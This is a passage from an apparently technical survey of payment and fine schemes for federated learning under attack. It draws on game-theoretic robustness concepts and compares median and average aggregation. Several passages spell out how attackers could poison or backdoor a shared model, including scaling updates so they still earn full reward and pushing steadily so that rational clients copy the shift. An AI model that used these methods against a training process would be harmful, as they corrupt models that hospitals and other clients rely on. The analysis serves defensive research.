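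Zhao and colleagues assume that attackers keep pushing the model in a consistent direction, as those in their tests did. An attacker might instead send one harmful update and then behave honestly for 100 rounds before anyone noticed. Its last ten updates would show no trace of the attack, so subtracting them could remove useful training and leave the backdoor in place. Retraining without that client would avoid this problem, but it would not recover money from fraudulent payments the model had already approved.

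## When honest, paid and hostile clients train together

Robust aggregation works only while hostile clients are a minority, and payments can help keep them in the minority. Suppose 100 clients train a model. Of these, 35 are altruistic and follow the protocol whatever it pays, 60 are rational, and five are attackers who ignore payments. Without payments, all 60 rational clients may have a reason to distort their updates, so up to 65 clients may deviate, and no robust rule can give a guarantee against that many. If payments keep the 60 honest, only the five attackers deviate.

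Payments help even if they persuade only some of the rational clients. The table applies the general minimum for the robustness coefficient κ, f/(n − 2f), to this example. It gives the smallest worst-case error that any rule could guarantee, as a multiple of the typical spread of honest updates:

| Rational clients kept honest | Clients that may deviate | Smallest guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
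| 0 | 65 | no limit |
| 16 | 49 | 4.9 |
| 45 | 20 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 5 | 0.24 |

Payments also reduce the risk that the server happens to pick many hostile clients for a round. If only five of the 100 clients are hostile and the server picks ten at random, the chance that it picks all five is about one in 300,000.

The figure of 65 is pessimistic because a client that exaggerates its updates for its own benefit does less harm than a colluding saboteur. But payments help only if they still influence rational clients when attackers take part.

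### Guarantees that allow for attackers

A standard Nash guarantee assumes that every other client is honest. If an attacker takes part, honesty might still be a client's best choice, but the guarantee no longer applies.

In economics, implementation means designing rules under which players' equilibrium behaviour produces the outcome the designer wants. In 2002, the economist Kfir Eliaz proposed a fault-tolerant version. According to *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018), Eliaz's version requires each ordinary player's strategy to be a best response no matter what the faulty players do, as long as there are at most t of them. It does not require the ordinary players to be as well off as they would be without the faults.

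Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern added that requirement in 2006 with the (k, t)-robust equilibrium, which has two parts:

- **Immunity:** no group of up to t players can make any other player worse off, whatever the group does.
- **Resilience:** no group of up to k rational players can all gain by deviating together, even with the help of t others.

If σ is the recommended strategy for everyone, T is the group of attackers and τ is whatever they do instead, immunity requires

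$$u_i(\sigma_{-T}, \tau_T) \ge u_i(\sigma)$$

for every player i outside T. A Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust, since it allows for one self-interested player and no attackers. The example with 100 clients needs at least (1, 5)-robustness, and (60, 5)-robustness if all the rational clients might collude.

Whether a game can be immune depends on how much the players rely on one another. *Gamu Blue* (Taweel, Yıldız and Küpçü, 2024) presents a tool that calculates these properties and tests it on two games. In one, a customer pays several contractors to do the same calculation. If their answers differ, the honest contractors help identify the lazy ones and collect a bounty. With the paper's sample values, an honest contractor earns 10 if everyone else works and an expected 20 if someone else is lazy. This game stays immune even if all the other contractors misbehave.

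In the other game, one device in a wireless network should forward a message for everyone. The other devices each gain 2 if it does and nothing if it doesn't, so a single saboteur can harm them all. Federated learning is closer to this game, because clients use the model that the others help to train. With plain averaging, one attacker can make that model worse for everyone.

### Compensation for a damaged model

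Under the definition of immunity, a player's utility includes money, so a payment rule can satisfy the definition without protecting the model. Dorner and colleagues propose fining rival firms and passing each firm's fines on to the others. Suppose one of ten firms adds noise of size α. Every other firm's squared error rises by α²/100, and each receives an average of (80/9)Cα²/100 from the attacker. If C is at least 0.1125, this payment fully compensates a firm that values accuracy and money equally. That threshold is nine times the minimum C needed to deter a firm with w = 1.

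An attacker who doesn't care about payments would pay and continue the attack. The other firms would be no worse off by this measure, although their estimates could be useless. Compensating a hospital would not help the patients whose scans the model misreads. Compensation also requires the attacker to have enough money for the server to collect.

### Outcomes the designer can accept

In *Safe implementation*, Gavan and Penta (2025) place a condition on the outcome itself. The designer lists the acceptable outcomes for each state of the world, and the rules must produce the intended outcome in equilibrium and an acceptable one if up to k players deviate. One version accepts any outcome within a fixed distance of the intended one, which is close to what robust aggregation offers.

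The condition also restricts punishments, because a mistake or an attack might trigger them. Gavan and Penta give the example of a competition authority that wants to open three national markets when demand is high. To stop the firms from colluding, it has to threaten to let an indebted firm go bankrupt. But then a single firm's deviation when demand is low could cause the same bankruptcy, which would be politically unacceptable. The authority therefore has to give up the threat, so it can't get the competition it wants when demand is high.

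Similarly, attackers could harm honest clients by exploiting the version of Dorner's scheme that punishes suspicious clients with noisier answers. Suppose attackers shift the average message by four times the typical spread of honest messages. An honest client's expected squared distance from the average then rises about 17-fold, and so does the squared error the server adds to that client's answer.

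Gavan and Penta also prove that if players' preferences can vary widely enough, some plausible safety requirements are impossible to meet under any equilibrium concept. Their model assumes that every player knows the true state of the world. Clients know only their own data, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is a reason to doubt that one set of payments could be safe against every possible motive.

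### When following the attackers costs less

A fine for distance from the average can lead rational clients to copy an attack. The calculation below is new, but it needs only the payment formula of Dorner and colleagues. If a₋ᵢ is the average message of all clients except i, their redistributed fine equals

$$p_i = C\,\frac{(N-1)^2-1}{N^2}\,\|m_i - a_{-i}\|^2 \;-\; \frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\|m_j - a_{-i}\|^2 .$$

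In the earlier example, the messages were 10, 11 and 15, and C = 1. For the firm that sent 15, the other two firms' messages average 10.5, and the formula gives a payment of 6.75 − 0.25 = 6.5, the same as before.

Client i cannot affect the last term, so it pays least by getting as close as possible to the others' average. If everyone else is honest, it does this by reporting honestly. Now suppose t attackers all add the same shift B to their messages, and rational clients expect this. There are also h altruistic clients, who add nothing, and r rational clients, who each add x. If the fine outweighs the rational clients' other motives, each of them matches the average shift of the others:

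$$x = \frac{tB + (r-1)x}{N-1} .$$

Since N = h + r + t, this gives

$$x = \frac{tB}{h+t} .$$

The average message moves by the same amount. With 35 altruistic clients and five attackers, it moves by 5/40, or 12.5%, of B. If the rational clients had stayed honest, it would have moved by 5% of B.

The shift could build up gradually. If the rational clients first respond to the attackers alone, they each add 5.1% of B. If they then respond to one another as well, this rises to 8.1%, then 9.9%, and approaches 12.5%. They don't need to know that there is an attack, because a client that sees the others' average stay in one place can save money by moving towards it.

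The rational clients only copy the others, so the average ends up where 35 altruistic clients and five attackers would have put it on their own. With only five altruistic clients, the five attackers would move it by half of B. With none, a single attacker could eventually move it by the whole of B.

The strength of the pull depends on what else the rational clients want. In the game between rival firms, each firm gains when its rivals' estimates are biased, so it has another reason to add to the attackers' shift. If all the firms rely fully on the shared average, including this motive raises the movement from 12.5% to 14.7% of B when C = 0.1. With C at 0.1 and no attack, an honest firm's payment has a standard deviation of only about 0.14, which many firms could afford. Near the minimum of C ≈ 0.0001, the rival firms' other motives outweigh the fine and the calculation no longer applies.

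### Attacks that rational clients cannot predict

The pull disappears if the attackers' shift is unpredictable and averages zero. Suppose they toss a coin in each round to choose between +B and −B. A rational client must send its message before seeing the result. If it adds a shift b, its expected squared distance from the others' average rises by b², because its shift is as likely to be in the wrong direction as in the right one. It therefore does best with b = 0. This fits the bound on random noise that Dorner and colleagues prove for many rounds of training.

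Attackers lose most of their effect by being unpredictable. Over 100 rounds, a steady shift that rational clients copy adds up to 12.5B if nothing corrects it. If attackers instead choose the direction by coin toss each round, the average moves by only 0.05B per round, and the total shift is typically about 0.5B. But a backdoor usually requires pushing the model repeatedly in one direction, which rational clients might learn to predict.

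Whether honesty is an equilibrium depends on how cautious clients are. Reynouard and colleagues point out that strong conditions such as (k, t)-robustness can rarely be met. They propose a weaker one, the BAR Nash equilibrium, in which each rational player chooses the best response to the worst the hostile players could do. If the attackers can push equally far in either direction and C is above its usual minimum, honesty meets this condition under the fine, because shifting away from honesty would leave the client more exposed to an attack from the other side.

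Honesty does not meet the stronger condition, because it is not the best response to every attack. A client that plans for the worst case stays honest, but a client that has seen the average move in the same direction for ten rounds may follow the average instead.

The rule that Chakarov and colleagues propose for clients who exaggerate does not reward them for sending updates closer to the attackers'. Its charge depends on an update's length, so moving closer lowers the charge only if the update also gets shorter.

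An attacker can still affect the charge by moving the model. If a fifth client that always reports a gradient of +3 joins the earlier four-client example, training settles at x = 1 instead of 1.25. Client 3's honest gradient then grows in length from 4.5 to 6, and the charge on it rises by 78%. The attack therefore strengthens client 3's existing incentive to understate its gradient.

### Measuring the fine from the median

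Robust aggregation does not solve the problem if the server calculates fines from the plain average. Suppose clients report a single number, honest messages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the five attackers each add B = 80. The rational clients then each add 10. The median shifts too, because 65 of the 100 messages have moved.

The table shows how far the result moves, in standard deviations of the honest messages. It treats the population as large enough to ignore random variation:

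| How the server combines messages | How it measures the fine | Rational clients stay honest | Rational clients minimise the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | From the average | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Median | From the average | 0.07 | 9.3 |
| Median | From the median | 0.07 | 0.18 |

If the server used the median and charged no fine, the attackers could move the result by only 0.07, provided the rational clients were honest for other reasons. Adding a fine measured from the average raises this to 9.3, and a larger B would raise it further. If the server measures the fine from the median too, the attackers can move the result by 0.18, however large B is.

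The attackers would move the median by the same 0.18 if they were five of 40 clients. The rational clients again have no influence of their own, so this protection requires more altruistic clients than attackers. If there are no altruistic clients and 95 rational clients move to the previous median in each round, the five attackers push the median up by another 0.07 every time, for a total of about 6.6 after 100 rounds.

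Dorner and colleagues tested median-based fines on FeMNIST with dishonest clients who added random noise and cared about money. The test therefore does not show how rational clients would respond to a steady push from attackers who ignore the fines.

### Paying for agreement with one other client

The newer agreement rule, from *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, compares clients in pairs instead of measuring their distance from an average. One version uses the signs of an update, so each parameter becomes a question with two possible answers, up or down. For clients i and j, the rule chooses a parameter k at random and pays 1 if their signs match. It then compares client i's sign for another parameter, p, with client j's sign for a different one, q, and subtracts 1 if those match:

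$$\text{payment} = \mathbf{1}\{r_i^k = r_j^k\} - \mathbf{1}\{r_i^p = r_j^q\} .$$

Here r is the reported sign, and each term is 1 if the two signs match and 0 if they don't. A client that reports "up" for every parameter matches its peer equally often in both comparisons, so it earns nothing on average.

Suppose up and down are equally common and an honest client is wrong 10% of the time. Two honest clients agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The second comparison matches half the time, so the expected payment is 0.32. If the peer reverses every sign, the chance of a match falls to 0.18 and the expected payment to −0.32. If a share λ of all clients reverse their signs and α is the error rate, an honest client expects

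$$(1-2\lambda)\left[\tfrac12 - 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\right] .$$

An honest client's expected payment is 0.288 when 5% of clients are hostile, 0.064 when 40% are, and zero when 50% are. A client that reverses its signs expects to lose the same amount, which is why the rule needs an honest majority. With more than two possible answers, the limit on the share of hostile clients depends on the kinds of errors that honest and hostile clients make.

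The margin also has to cover the cost of training. A client that sends random signs earns nothing but avoids that cost. If honest training costs the equivalent of 0.1 per comparison, it is worthwhile only if fewer than 34% of clients are hostile. The server can raise all payments to compensate, but it needs a rough estimate of λ to know by how much.

In tests on fine-tuning language models, honest clients earned between 0.21 and 0.45, while clients that reversed the signs of their updates earned between −0.37 and −0.46. Clients that sent zeros or random updates earned about nothing. Clients that repeated an old update earned less the older it was. The tests compared each strategy only with an honest peer, so these results do not show how attackers affect honest clients' pay.

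The margin shrinks considerably when clients hold different data. When the researchers divided handwritten digits very unevenly among five clients, honest clients earned only 0.039 and deviating clients earned −0.039. If two clients have no classes in common, they earn nothing from being compared with each other.

The rule also has a dishonest equilibrium. If all 60 rational clients joined the five attackers in reversing their signs, 65% of clients would be dishonest. Each would earn about 0.096, and a client that returned to honesty alone would earn −0.096, so none would have a reason to do so. The rational clients have no reason to switch to dishonesty together, since they earn 0.288 when they are honest.

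### Full pay for a harmful update

These results protect the honest clients' incentives but not the model. The paper's algorithm uses the scores only to set rewards, then averages every client's update, including those with negative scores. An attacker who doesn't care about payment can reverse the signs of its updates, lose money and still damage the model.

An attacker can do damage without losing money. Multiplying an update by 30 leaves every sign unchanged, so the client still earns the full reward, while plain averaging gives its update 30 times as much influence. This scaling would suit the one-round backdoor attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Clipping would limit the scaling, and taking the majority sign for each parameter would remove its effect. The server would have to add either measure separately from the payments.

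### Attackers who give rewards away

An attacker can also weaken incentives by giving some participants everything they want. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2008), in *The Lotus-Eater Attack*, studied systems in which participants help others only while they need something in return. Participants whose needs the attacker has met may stop helping the rest. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which sailors who eat the lotus no longer care about going home.

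The main example is BAR Gossip, a system for distributing live video. Its participants exchange missing pieces one for one. The attacker gives pieces to a chosen group, whose members then have little reason to trade. In a simulation with 250 participants, the attacker tried to supply 70% of them. The others needed more than 93% of the pieces to watch the video.

An attacker who refused to cooperate had to control 42% of participants to make the video unusable for those left out. One who gave pieces away during normal exchanges needed 22%. If the attacker could send pieces at any time, 4% was enough, even though it received only 39% of the pieces directly from the broadcaster.

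A similar attack on federated learning would require clients that stop participating once they have earned enough. Kash and colleagues note that in systems with their own currency, a rational participant may work only until its balance reaches a target. A hospital might join to pay for a new server and leave once it has earned the money. The payment rules discussed here assume that clients value each additional dollar equally, which rules out this behaviour.

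Redistributed fines would give attackers an easy way to make such payments. In the B = 80 example, with C = 0.1 and honest rational clients, each of the other 95 clients would receive about 29 units per round from the five attackers' fines. Perfect sharing would reduce a client's squared error by only about 1 unit. If the 60 rational clients took the money and left, attackers would make up 12.5% of the remaining clients instead of 5%. Clients who stayed would have a financial reason not to report the attackers.

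Kash and colleagues noticed the same conflict of interest. A rational participant may not report someone who gives it too much, so they suggest using participants that follow the protocol regardless of their own gain to do the reporting. They also tested exchanges in which participants gave one more piece than they received. Together with a modest increase in another form of sharing, this raised the share of participants an attacker needed by almost 50%. In federated learning, a cap on what a client can receive per round would limit the attack, but the server would then have to keep the surplus or spend it elsewhere.

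The researchers call this an attack on incentives and argue that equilibrium concepts should allow for hostile and rational participants working together, even without an agreement. Rational clients who reduce their fines by following an attacker's shift would be another example.

### Proofs that combine fines and attackers

Reynouard and colleagues prove that fines can work even when some participants are hostile. Their setting is not federated learning but the committees that approve new blocks on some blockchains. Members are supposed to check each block, but checking takes effort and other members will probably do it. Without fines, approving unchecked blocks is an equilibrium under a wide range of conditions.

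The researchers show that fines for visible violations make honest checking an equilibrium, even if the numbers of hostile and selfish members change slightly. If the system also inserts deliberate errors for members to find, honest checking remains an equilibrium for any numbers of these members up to fixed limits. The researchers criticise an earlier solution because it required the designer to know the exact number of each type of member, which would also be difficult in federated learning.

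The deliberate errors work because the right answer is known in advance, so the system can catch anyone who approves a false block. A federated learning server usually has no correct update to compare with a client's. If clients reported labels for shared examples, the server could insert test examples with known labels, but this would check the reported labels rather than the updates clients send.

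Removing the server creates further requirements. Abraham and colleagues ask when players can replace a trusted mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. With 100 players, five of them hostile, they can always do this without cryptography or threats of punishment if no more than 28 rational players collude. If the others can credibly punish deviation, the limit rises to 42. With cryptography and a trusted system for verifying identities, it rises to 94, though players may still gain very slightly by deviating.

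These results only preserve the robustness that an equilibrium already has with a trusted mediator, so they would not help a network that uses plain averaging, where one attacker can harm everyone even if the server is honest. A proof for federated learning would need to show that the aggregation rule limits the attackers' influence, and that honesty is still the rational clients' best choice when they can see which way the attackers are pushing the model.
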